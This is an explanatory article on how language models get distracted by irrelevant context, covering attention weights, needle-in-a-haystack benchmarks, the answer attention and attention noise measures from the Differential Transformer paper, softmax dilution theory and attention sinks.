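# Answer attention and attention noise as measures of distraction in language models

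## What does it mean for a language model to be distracted?

A language model is distracted when it can answer a question but gets it wrong once someone adds irrelevant text. Researchers study this failure with two measures of the model's attention as it answers. Answer attention is the share that falls on the passage containing the answer, and attention noise is the share that falls on irrelevant text. Distraction matters because people now give language models whole case files, code repositories and months of old conversation, most of which is usually irrelevant to the question.

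"Attention" has a technical meaning here, which differs from the everyday one.

### Attention weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, called the context, then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. Attention is the part of a layer that lets one token's list use information from the lists of other tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for every token it processes.

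A head derives three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every visible token, meaning the token itself and everything before it. The comparison consists of multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the lists' length, $d$. The result is the attention score $s_j$ of token $j$. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores of all $n$ visible tokens into attention weights $a_j$:

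$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose the context holds three tokens, "code", "4821" and "is", and a head reads from the last of them. (Real models split such a number into several tokens; the example treats it as one.)

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
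|---|---|---|---|
| code | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 4821 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the values were the single numbers 3, 10 and 0, the head would output about 7.4, which is mostly the value of "4821" with a little of "code" mixed in. If the score of "code" then rises from 1 to 2, the weight on "4821" drops from 0.67 to 0.47, although its own score has not changed. This happens because the weights always sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

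An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives a large share of the attention weight regardless of its content. Sinks appear whether or not anything distracts the model, so the total weight on "irrelevant" tokens means little until the researcher has decided how to treat sinks.

### A definition by behaviour

A piece of text distracts a model when adding it changes the model's answer from correct to wrong, while the question, the evidence and the correct answer stay the same. The evidence is the set of tokens that contain the information needed for the correct answer.

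Anyone with access to a chatbot can apply this definition, but it takes some care. The model has to be able to answer the question without the added text, and someone has to check that the added text doesn't change the correct answer. Models also often pick their tokens partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. Experimenters therefore tend to turn the randomness off or count results over many trials.

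Irrelevant text ranges from harmless to very harmful. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence of evidence in a long context, "The secret code of the river is 4821", and then asked for the code of the river. Neutral filler, such as "The grass is green" repeated many times, does not resemble the evidence. A distractor resembles the evidence or the question, such as "The secret code of the lake is 7350." A rival statement is a distractor that gives a different answer to the question, such as "The secret code of the river is 9064."

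With neutral filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed 96 to 100 percent accurate at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When Liu kept the question, evidence and length the same but replaced the filler with sentences in the format of the evidence, including rival statements, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Other researchers make a similar distinction. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a benchmark called NoisyBench to test random documents and random chat separately from text written to resemble the question.

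The definition fits rival statements poorly, though. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821, another gives it as 9064, and nothing marks either as false or out of date, even a careful human couldn't tell which is right. One answer counts as correct only because the experimenter chose it. A model that answers 9064 has picked one of two contradictory claims, which seems a different failing from losing a fact among sentences about grass.

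### Needles in haystacks

The usual test of whether a model can find a fact in a long context is the needle in a haystack. The tester places one sentence, the needle, in a long document of unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Repeating this with different document lengths and needle positions shows where the model fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Greg Kamradt was one of the first people to run the test, on the long-context models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2023. The original haystack was a series of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

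Models soon scored almost perfectly. The retrieval-software company Chroma pointed out in *Context Rot* (2025) that this proves less than it seems to, because the needle and the question usually share words, and a model can succeed by matching them. NoLiMa, a harder version of the test, removes the shared words. In one example, the needle is that a character named Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Answering also requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki, so a model may fail even if it finds the needle.

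In multi-needle tests, the needles act as distractors for one another. In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the haystack is a long conversation in which a user requests poems, essays and the like. The current version, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes it, contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third of eight. The other seven replies are distractors by design, since each answers the same request and differs from the target mainly in its position in the conversation.

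### From school mathematics to context rot

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that a single irrelevant sentence can lead a model astray, even in a short context. They started from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. To each problem they added one irrelevant sentence from a template and checked by hand that the solution stayed the same. This gave 58,052 variants, of which they tested 4,000. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

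The main model in this 2023 study was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. With chain-of-thought prompting, where a worked example leads the model to write out its steps, it solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the variants. The added sentences did more harm when they resembled the problem. Accuracy was 63.1 percent when the sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7 percent when it was on another topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem than when it was about a stranger, though the difference was smaller.

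Only 6 percent of the base problems were solved correctly no matter which sentence was added. This is less bad than it sounds, because each problem had about 40 variants. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 only about 13 percent of the time.

The individual mistakes are more informative. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months and, in the added sentence, her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct answer, her spending on soap for the year, is $48. Under one prompting method the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and answered $960, and a reader can see the irrelevant number in its working. Under chain-of-thought prompting it answered $96 without using the ten, so the added sentence apparently changed the answer without leaving such a trace.

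The model could still solve these problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem, at least one answer was right for 99.7 percent of the problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88.1 percent. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy less, to 77.8 percent.

These models are old and the numbers are out of date, but the effect persists in newer models. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic problems in which the irrelevant material could be controlled exactly, and found that this material affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic.

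By then much of the concern had shifted to input length. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks that stayed simple while the input grew. The needle experiments used eight input lengths and eleven needle positions, and the tests took 194,480 model calls in total. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Chroma called this decline "context rot" in its report.

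Chroma tested distraction directly by asking models for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The needle contains the answer, which is to write every week. Chroma also wrote four distractors, including one with advice from a professor and one with the worst advice from the same classmate. A single distractor lowered performance, and all four together lowered it further. Some distractors did more damage than others, and the differences grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one, and an accuracy score counts both as errors.

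Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories, once with full prompts averaging about 113,000 tokens and once with prompts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did better with the short prompts. This test comes close to the behavioural definition at a realistic scale, but the long prompts contain both neutral material and distractors, so it cannot separate the harm of either from the harm of length itself. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack essays into random order than when it left them in their original order. Chroma does not explain what causes any of these results, and suggests that researchers study how the structure of the input influences attention.

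### Models of late 2026

The best models now rarely fail needle tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 percent on the eight-needle version of MRCR for contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent for contexts up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. In a blog post also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, the day of the release, Willison (2026) thought that OpenAI may have solved one of the long-standing problems with long contexts.

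Models can do poorly on long inputs for reasons other than distraction. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a benchmark of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, at 43.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.7 percent. But piecing together a medical history is hard even without irrelevant text, so these scores are weak evidence of distraction.

Slightly older models provide a cleaner case. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for the one run of five in alphabetical order. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at high reasoning effort, found the run in 97 percent of trials. When they scattered eight near misses through the list, each a run of five with one pair swapped, its accuracy fell to 1 percent. When they moved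 the near misses next to the target, its accuracy rose to 98 percent. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 62 percent to 0, then rose to 70 percent.

By the behavioural definition, the scattered near misses distracted Opus 4.6 almost as much as possible. But the main cause of failure across models was reaching the 16,000-token output limit. A model that mistakes a near miss for the target has a different problem from one that keeps checking candidates until it reaches the limit, but both get the same score. The score also doesn't measure how close a correct answer came to being wrong.

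Liu argues that researchers should measure attention as well as accuracy, since measuring the attention weight on the evidence takes only a single pass through the model. Outside researchers can do this only with open models, which excludes GPT-6 Astra and most other top-ranked systems. For open models, the question is whether the attention weights show distraction that output accuracy alone does not explain.

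## How are answer attention and attention noise measured?

Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University named attention noise and published a table of both measures in *Differential Transformer* (2025, first posted in October 2024). In their new kind of transformer, each head computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. They wanted to show that this design attends less to irrelevant text than a standard transformer does.

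Ye and colleagues used a needle test with several needles. Each needle is a short sentence that assigns a "magic number" to a city, and the model has to give the number for the city in the question. They placed the needle with the answer at five depths, from the start of the context (0%) to the end (100%), and put the other needles at random positions. They compared a standard and a differential model, each with about 2.8 billion parameters. They call the measured values "attention scores", but these are attention weights in the sense used here, since they come after the softmax.

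| Depth of the answer | Standard model: answer attention | Standard model: attention noise | Differential model: answer attention | Differential model: attention noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The standard model put about half of its attention weight on irrelevant text (attention noise), wherever the answer was in the context. Its answer attention rose from 3 percent when the answer was at the start of the context to 9 percent when it was at the end.

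The two measures do not add up to 1. At a depth of 0%, they add up to 0.54 for the standard model, so 0.46 of its attention weight falls on neither the answer nor the irrelevant text. For the differential model, that share is 0.72. The opening figure of the preprint *Differential Transformer* (2024) shows where the remaining weight goes when the answer is in the middle of the context.

| Part of the input | Standard model | Differential model |
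|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-sequence token | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Answer | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Question | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before the first word of every input, is a typical attention sink. The differential model puts 0.50 less weight on irrelevant text than the standard model. Only 0.28 of that goes to the answer, while 0.16 goes to the sink and 0.06 to the question.

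### Missing details

The standard model has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all, whose weights must be reduced to a single number such as 0.03. Ye and colleagues do not state which heads or layers they used, how they combined the heads, or which token they measured from. They do not give the context length or the number of needles for the attention figures either. They ran 50 samples at each combination of depth and length for the accuracy tests, but don't say whether the attention figures come from the same samples.

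The paper's seven appendices cover the implementation, training settings and further experiments, but do not describe how attention was measured. The slides that Ye and colleagues presented at ICLR in April 2025 do not describe it either. Microsoft's code folder for *Diff Transformer* contains several versions of the attention module and a short example, but no file whose name suggests a measurement script.

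Ye and colleagues say they normalised the figures but do not say how. For a standard model, normalising changes nothing, because softmax weights already sum to 1. Differential weights can be negative, so they can be normalised in more than one way. *Understanding Differential Transformer* (2025), for example, rescales their absolute values.

Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the measurement. One of the *Differential Transformer* authors wrote in the paper's discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the team would not release the trained models there. Checking the table may therefore require training both models from scratch.

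The interpretation of the table depends heavily on the number of needles. In contexts of about 4,000 tokens, the standard model's accuracy was 1.00 with a single needle and 0.55 with six needles and two cities to look up. If the attention figures come from single-needle contexts of that length, putting 3 percent of the attention weight on the answer was enough for a perfect score. If they come from contexts with many needles, the low answer attention may have accompanied many wrong answers. The table does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether low answer attention accompanied errors.

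### Formulas for both measures

Let $a^{h}_{j}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ from the reading position, which is the token from which the researcher measures attention. Let $E$ be the set of evidence tokens, $I$ the set of irrelevant tokens and $H$ the set of heads that the researcher has chosen, with $|H|$ the number of heads in it. Then

$$\text{answer attention} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\,\sum_{j \in E} a^{h}_{j}$$

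$$\text{attention noise} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\,\sum_{j \in I} a^{h}_{j}$$

Each measure is the total attention weight on its set of tokens within a head, averaged over the heads. In a standard model, the weight that neither measure includes falls on the attention sink, the question, and any instructions or formatting, so subtracting answer attention from 1 does not give attention noise.

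Liu measured attention as well as accuracy in the experiment with the secret code of the river and describes the procedure in much more detail than Ye and colleagues do.

| Choice | Ye and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Answer spans", extent not stated | The whole evidence sentence |
| Reading position | Not stated | Last token of the prompt |
| Heads | Not stated | The eight with the most weight on the evidence in a short context |
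| Combining the heads | Not stated | Average |
| Attention sink | Outside both sums | Outside the sum, no rescaling |
| Attention noise | Reported | Not reported |
| Context length | Not stated for the attention figures | 512 to 32,768 tokens |

Choosing the evidence tokens takes some judgement. In the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821", the evidence could be the whole sentence or just the number. A head that copies the number may put nearly all its weight on the digits, while another head may use the word "river" to find the right sentence. Counting the whole sentence includes the attention to both "river" and the digits, and can only raise answer attention compared with counting the number alone.

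The irrelevant set can also contain both distractors, such as needles about other cities, and neutral filler. A single figure for attention noise combines the attention weight on both, so adding up the weight on each separately would better show what distracted the model.

### The reading position

The usual reading position is the last token before the answer, because the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token there. Liu ends every prompt with "The secret code of the river is" so that the next token has to begin the number.

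With an ordinary chat prompt, the answer may not come right after the prompt's last token. Asked for the code, a chat model may begin its reply with "The code is", so at the last token of the prompt it is not yet predicting the number. A researcher who measures attention there may find little weight on the evidence even though the model is about to answer correctly. It is better to supply the first words of the reply, as Liu does, or to wait until the model has written them. Choosing where to measure is even harder with models that write out long chains of reasoning, since they may retrieve the evidence hundreds of tokens before they state the answer.

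The answer usually takes several tokens. Among Liu's models, the Qwen and SmolLM2 models split the four-digit code into five tokens, and the OLMo and Llama models split it into three. Liu scores the probability of the whole number but measures attention only once, before its first token. If the correct code is 4821 and a rival statement gives 4830, a model copying from the rival statement still gets the first two digits right and makes its first mistake at the third. Measuring attention before the first digit could miss that mistake.

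Information can also reach the reading position indirectly. An early layer may copy the code from the evidence to the word "river" in the question, and a later layer may then copy it from "river" to the last token. The weight in that second step falls on the question, so it counts towards neither measure, although it carries the answer. The code can also pass through an irrelevant word that comes after the evidence, and the weight on that word then counts as attention noise. The standard model of Ye and colleagues puts four times as much weight on the question as on the answer. Some of that weight may be indirect use of the answer, but attention weights alone can't show how much.

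### Heads and averaging

Models that distribute their attention very differently can have the same average answer attention over all heads. An average of 0.03 over 672 heads could mean that every head puts 3 percent of its weight on the answer, or that 20 heads put all their weight there and the other 652 put none. A model of the second kind may be excellent at finding answers.

Many heads also do work unrelated to finding the answer, such as tracking grammar, and they lower the average even when the model is working normally. Liu therefore uses only eight heads for each setup. To choose them, Liu gives the model a short context containing only the evidence and the question, and picks the heads with the most weight on the evidence. Liu then measures those same heads in the longer contexts.

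Liu picked eight heads because they attend to the evidence, which makes the numbers much larger. Even in contexts full of competing statements, these heads put on average 0.17 to 0.31 of their weight on the evidence, depending on the model. Ye and colleagues report only 0.03, but they may have averaged over all heads, so the difference doesn't show that Liu's models are less distracted.

Picking heads in a short context can let in heads that don't favor evidence over other text. The evidence and question together come to roughly 35 tokens, and more than a third of those are evidence, so a head that spread its weight evenly would put more than a third of it on the evidence. Liu's eight heads average more than this, between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short context, but one or two of them could still be heads that don't respond to evidence specifically.

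Part of any drop in attention from the short context to a long one also comes from choosing the top heads, not from the added text. A head that ranked high in one context partly by chance tends to put less weight on the evidence in the next. Comparing neutral filler with competing statements at the same length largely avoids this problem, because Liu measures the same heads in both.

Averaging over trials can also hide differences between them. A mean of 0.03 could come from 0.03 on every trial, or from 0.06 on half the trials and zero on the rest. To find out whether low answer attention goes with wrong answers, a researcher needs to record the answer attention and whether the answer was correct on each trial. Liu did this and released the data.

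### The attention sink

Attention sinks take up a lot of weight, as Gu, Pang and colleagues note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In Ye and colleagues' retrieval example, the standard model gives the beginning-of-sequence token more than ten times as much weight as the answer.

A researcher can leave the attention sink out of both measures, count it as noise, or remove it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. These choices give very different values for an answer in the middle of the context.

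| Treatment of the sink | Standard model: answer | Standard model: noise | Differential model: answer | Differential model: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of both sums | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Counted as noise | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Removed, rest rescaled | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The standard model has 26 times as much attention noise as the differential model if the sink is left out, but only 1.7 times as much if the sink is counted as noise. Ye and colleagues seem right to leave it out, since a sink isn't a sign of distraction. But a reader who sees only the headline figures could easily think the differential model puts nearly all its weight on the answer, when it puts more on the sink.

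The size of the sink also varies between inputs. One of the paper's authors wrote on Hugging Face that models attend more to the beginning-of-sequence token when the context contains less useful information. According to the same author, this token gets about 25 percent of the attention weight in the standard model and less than 5 percent in the differential one during ordinary text prediction. In the retrieval example, it gets 32 percent in the standard model and 48 percent in the differential one.

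A larger sink share lowers answer attention even when the balance of attention between the answer and the irrelevant text stays the same. If the sink's share in the standard model rises from 0.32 to 0.50 and everything else shrinks in proportion, answer attention falls from 0.03 to about 0.02. Rescaling would remove this effect. Liu does not rescale and lists this among the study's limitations, so some of the variation in Liu's measure may come from the sink rather than from competing text. The ratio of answer attention to attention noise is the same with or without rescaling, so it is useful to report alongside the two measures.

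### Total weight and weight per token

Ye and colleagues say that the standard transformer assigns too much attention to irrelevant context. But the context contains far more irrelevant text than evidence, so a large total of attention on the irrelevant text does not show that the model fails to distinguish the two.

Assume that the answer is 10 tokens long and that there are 3,900 irrelevant tokens. These lengths are made up for the example, as Ye and colleagues do not give theirs. With the standard model's figures for a depth of 0%, the average weights per token are

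$$\frac{0.03}{10} = 0.003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.51}{3900} \approx 0.00013.$$

The model strongly favors answer tokens, giving each one about 23 times as much attention weight as an irrelevant token. But it still attends mostly to noise, because the irrelevant text as a whole gets 17 times as much weight as the answer.

A head that spread its weight evenly over all 3,910 tokens would put 0.26 percent of it on the answer and 99.74 percent on the irrelevant text. The standard model puts about 12 times as much weight on the answer.

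The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If the answer consists of only the three tokens of a number, the ratio is about 76. If the answer has ten tokens again but the context has 64,000, the longest that Ye and colleagues tested, it is about 380. Rounding also matters. A reported 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the original ratio between 19 and 27. For the differential model, the ratio is around 10,000, but this is very rough because the model's noise figure of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Negative weights may also have cancelled positive ones in the noise figure, depending on how Ye and colleagues normalised them.

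Text length also affects total weight and weight per token differently. Suppose someone doubles the irrelevant text to 7,800 tokens and the new tokens get the same attention scores as the old ones. Within a single head, each answer token still gets 23 times as much weight as an irrelevant one, but answer attention falls from 0.03 to about 0.02 and attention noise rises from 0.51 to about 0.68. The model would therefore appear to get worse if a researcher reported only the totals, but not if they reported only the ratio.

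The ratio is the better measure of whether a head distinguishes evidence from other text. The totals matter because many small weights can add up to a large effect on the head's output. Ye and colleagues write that attention noise "ultimately drowns out the correct answer", but whether it does depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

If the values of the 3,900 irrelevant tokens were all the same size but pointed in random directions, they would largely cancel out. Together they would contribute about 0.008 times the size of one value to the head's output, while the answer could contribute up to 0.03 if its ten values all pointed the same way. The answer would then contribute more than the irrelevant tokens despite having only 3 percent of the weight. If the irrelevant values were all identical, they would contribute 0.51, far more than the answer. Real values presumably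 fall between these extremes, and neither answer attention nor attention noise shows where.

### Access to the weights

The software that runs language models usually doesn't keep the attention weights. For a context of 64,000 tokens, one head's weights form a grid of about 4.1 billion numbers. Fused attention kernels, which are programs that carry out all the steps of attention at once on a graphics chip, avoid storing this grid by working through the context in small blocks and returning only the head's output.

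Ye and colleagues use a kernel of this kind called FlashAttention. Their code runs it twice, once for each set of softmax weights, and subtracts the second output from the first. This gives the same result as subtracting the weights before applying them to the values, but doesn't require storing the differential weights in memory. The code in *Differential Transformer V2*, a later version of the design, also subtracts outputs. An ordinary run of such a model therefore leaves no attention weights to inspect.

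For each head, both measures need only the row of the grid that holds the weights from the reading position. A researcher can recompute that row by applying the softmax formula to the query at the reading position and the keys of all visible tokens, taken after the model has added its information about word order. For all 672 heads of the standard model at 64,000 tokens, the rows contain 43 million numbers, which fit easily on an ordinary computer. Liu ran the study's models on an Apple workstation and a laptop with a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

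Outsiders can't take these measurements on closed models. The companies that run them show users the output, and sometimes the probabilities of individual tokens, but not the queries, keys or attention weights. Outsiders therefore can't check whether findings from open models carry over. Liu measured attention in models of at most 3 billion parameters, so applying those results to closed models is a considerable leap.

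Some newer architectures have no softmax weights to measure. State-space models, for example, compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory and update it with each new token, instead of computing a separate weight for every earlier token. Hybrid models combine such layers with ordinary attention layers. Researchers can apply the formulas to a hybrid's attention layers, but its answer attention does not measure evidence that reaches the reading position through the other layers.

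## Why does attention go to irrelevant tokens?

Softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so in a long context, thousands of tiny weights on irrelevant tokens can add up to more than the weight on the evidence. Distractors make this worse when their scores are close to the evidence's score. Some weight also goes to the attention sink, for reasons that have little to do with distraction.

### Dilution

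Suppose the evidence is a single token whose score is higher by a margin $m$ than the scores of $N$ other tokens, which all score the same. The softmax formula then gives the evidence a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + N}.$$

| Margin | Weight with 1,000 other tokens | Weight with 32,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

With a margin of 6, the evidence gets about 400 times as much weight as any other single token, but only about 1 percent of the total when there are 32,000 others. Keeping half the weight on the evidence requires a margin of $\log N$ (the natural logarithm), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 10.4 for 32,000. Each doubling of the context adds 0.69 to the required margin.

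Suppose the margin is 12 and one of the 32,000 tokens is a rival with the same score as the evidence. The weight on the evidence falls from 0.84 to 0.46. Five such rivals lower it to 0.16. Each rival adds $e^{12}$ to the denominator, as much as 163,000 dissimilar tokens would, so one rival lowers the weight as much as making the context six times as long. Even a single rival that scores 1 below the evidence lowers the weight from 0.84 to 0.64.

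Liu draws the same conclusion from the softmax formula: a handful of near-copies can take more attention from the evidence than a thousand dissimilar tokens. This fits the secret-code experiment, where rival statements did harm and neutral filler did almost none. But the conclusion holds only when the margin is large. With a margin of 6, a rival gets as much weight as about 400 dissimilar tokens. Among 32,000 of those, it makes almost no difference because the evidence has already lost nearly all its weight to them.

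In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two of Google's open models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread of each head's scores, the gap between the highest and the lowest. The average spread was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, and the largest were 14.8 and 32.7. A token's margin over the others can't exceed the spread, so in a head with a spread of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7 percent of the weight. A margin of 12 is possible in these models, but only in heads with an unusually large spread.

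### Why softmax must disperse

Veličković and colleagues proved that dilution eventually affects every head in a transformer of the usual kind. The first step concerns softmax alone. If a head's scores have a spread of $\delta$, the weight $a_j$ on each of $n$ tokens satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. If the spread stays below a fixed limit while $n$ grows, every weight has to shrink towards zero.

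The second step shows that the spread has a fixed limit, assuming a finite vocabulary, layers that are continuous functions, heads that apply softmax to all tokens, and a temperature above zero. Because the vocabulary is finite, the vectors entering the first layer all lie within a bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, maps one bounded region to another. An attention layer takes weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, however long the input is, and so do the scores computed from them.

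The theorem describes attention as input length goes to infinity, and it doesn't establish how long an input must be before dispersion matters. For the Gemma 7B head with a spread of 32.7, the bound permits a weight of one half on a single token in a context of 100 trillion tokens, so near-perfect scores on needle tests at a million tokens are not evidence against the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to models that break one of its assumptions, such as by restricting heads to nearby tokens or using weights that need not sum to 1. Veličković and colleagues doubt that differential attention avoids dispersion, because each of its two softmax maps may disperse before the subtraction.

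They also showed dispersion at much smaller sizes. They trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and then gave it larger sets. Accuracy was 98.6 percent for 16 items, 81.3 percent for 256 and 12.4 percent for 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the weights were too spread out raised accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest score, but they warn that this would lower accuracy, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item.

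### The highest score among many distractors

The scores of irrelevant tokens vary, although the dilution formula assumes they are all the same. The more irrelevant tokens there are, the higher the highest score among them is likely to be. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) formalized this observation as a theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*.

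They assume one piece of evidence with a score of at most $\gamma$, and $N$ distractors with scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume that the model does no better than some base rate, such as guessing, when the weight on the evidence falls below a threshold, which could be one half. If even one distractor scores as high as the evidence, the evidence gets at most half the weight. The chance that no distractor scores that high is at most $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$.

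For evidence with a score of $4\sigma$, that chance falls quickly.

| Distractors | Chance that none scores as high as the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 32,000 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

A fairly small increase in the evidence's score makes up for this. The score must rise to about $4.75\sigma$ to get back to 0.97 with 32,000 distractors, and to about $5.4\sigma$ with a million. The required score grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, because the highest of $N$ normal draws grows at that rate.

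This minimum is often far too low because it accounts only for the highest-scoring distractor, while all the others also dilute the evidence. With $\sigma$ and the temperature both equal to 1 and 32,000 distractors, the formula puts the highest distractor score at around 4.6, but the evidence needs a score of about 10.9 to get half the weight. The highest-scoring distractors become the main problem only when scores vary so widely that a few distractors make up most of the softmax denominator, which at this length requires a $\sigma$ above about 4.6.

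The theorem's assumption of a normal distribution is also a simplification. Ghaffari and colleagues tested it on two open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences, recorded how much weight each head put on each of those other sentences, then took logarithms of the weights and standardised them. On both models the distribution had heavier tails than a normal one, so very high values were more common than the theorem assumes. With 100 sentences, the values were not independent either.

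The authors nevertheless found the highest values close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ in most cases, and concluded that the theorem gives the right scale. But for small $N$, that formula gives a value above the average maximum of normal draws, as the last column shows.

| Distractor sentences | Gemma-3-4B, mean maximum | Llama-3-8B, mean maximum | $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Mean maximum of $N$ normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
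| 20 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 4.18 | 2.63 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 3.03 | 2.51 |

Five of the six measured maxima are about a fifth higher than independent normal draws would give, and the sixth is 86 percent higher. The heavy tails seem to make the strongest distractors worse than the theorem predicts, and part of the agreement with $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is a coincidence.

Accuracy is harder to match to the theorem. Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a fact from a novel excerpt that also contained several decoys. It gave ten correct answers with 100 surrounding sentences and eight each with 300, 500 and 1,000. The theorem's bound keeps falling towards the base rate, which would be well below 80 percent for guessing among several candidates. The measured decline is a difference of two answers, with ten trials at each length.

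The theorem's largest omission is the differences among distractors, all of which it draws from the same distribution. A sentence giving another code for the same river is more likely to score high than a sentence about grass. Ghaffari and colleagues deal with this by letting $N$ stand for the "effective distractor count", the number of distractors with a realistic chance of scoring near the evidence. This explains why Gemma-3-4B stayed at 100 percent accuracy with 400 filler sentences in their tests but dropped to 33 percent when two of 50 distractors were rival statements. But they don't measure the effective count directly, and without that measurement the theorem can explain almost any result after the fact but predict little in advance.

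### Why attention sinks form

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and gave a simple explanation for them. An attention head's weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the context matches its query, so the head has to put the unneeded weight on some token. The first tokens are the easiest place to put it because every later token can attend to them.

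Xiao and colleagues found this while trying to save memory. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model's predictions depended on having some tokens in those positions, but it made little difference which ones.

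Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that shows what the sink is for. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector of any token in their example. Putting nearly all the weight on such a short vector makes the head's output close to zero, which in effect switches the head off. Gu and colleagues also found that the first token has unusually short keys and values. It still gets a high attention score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

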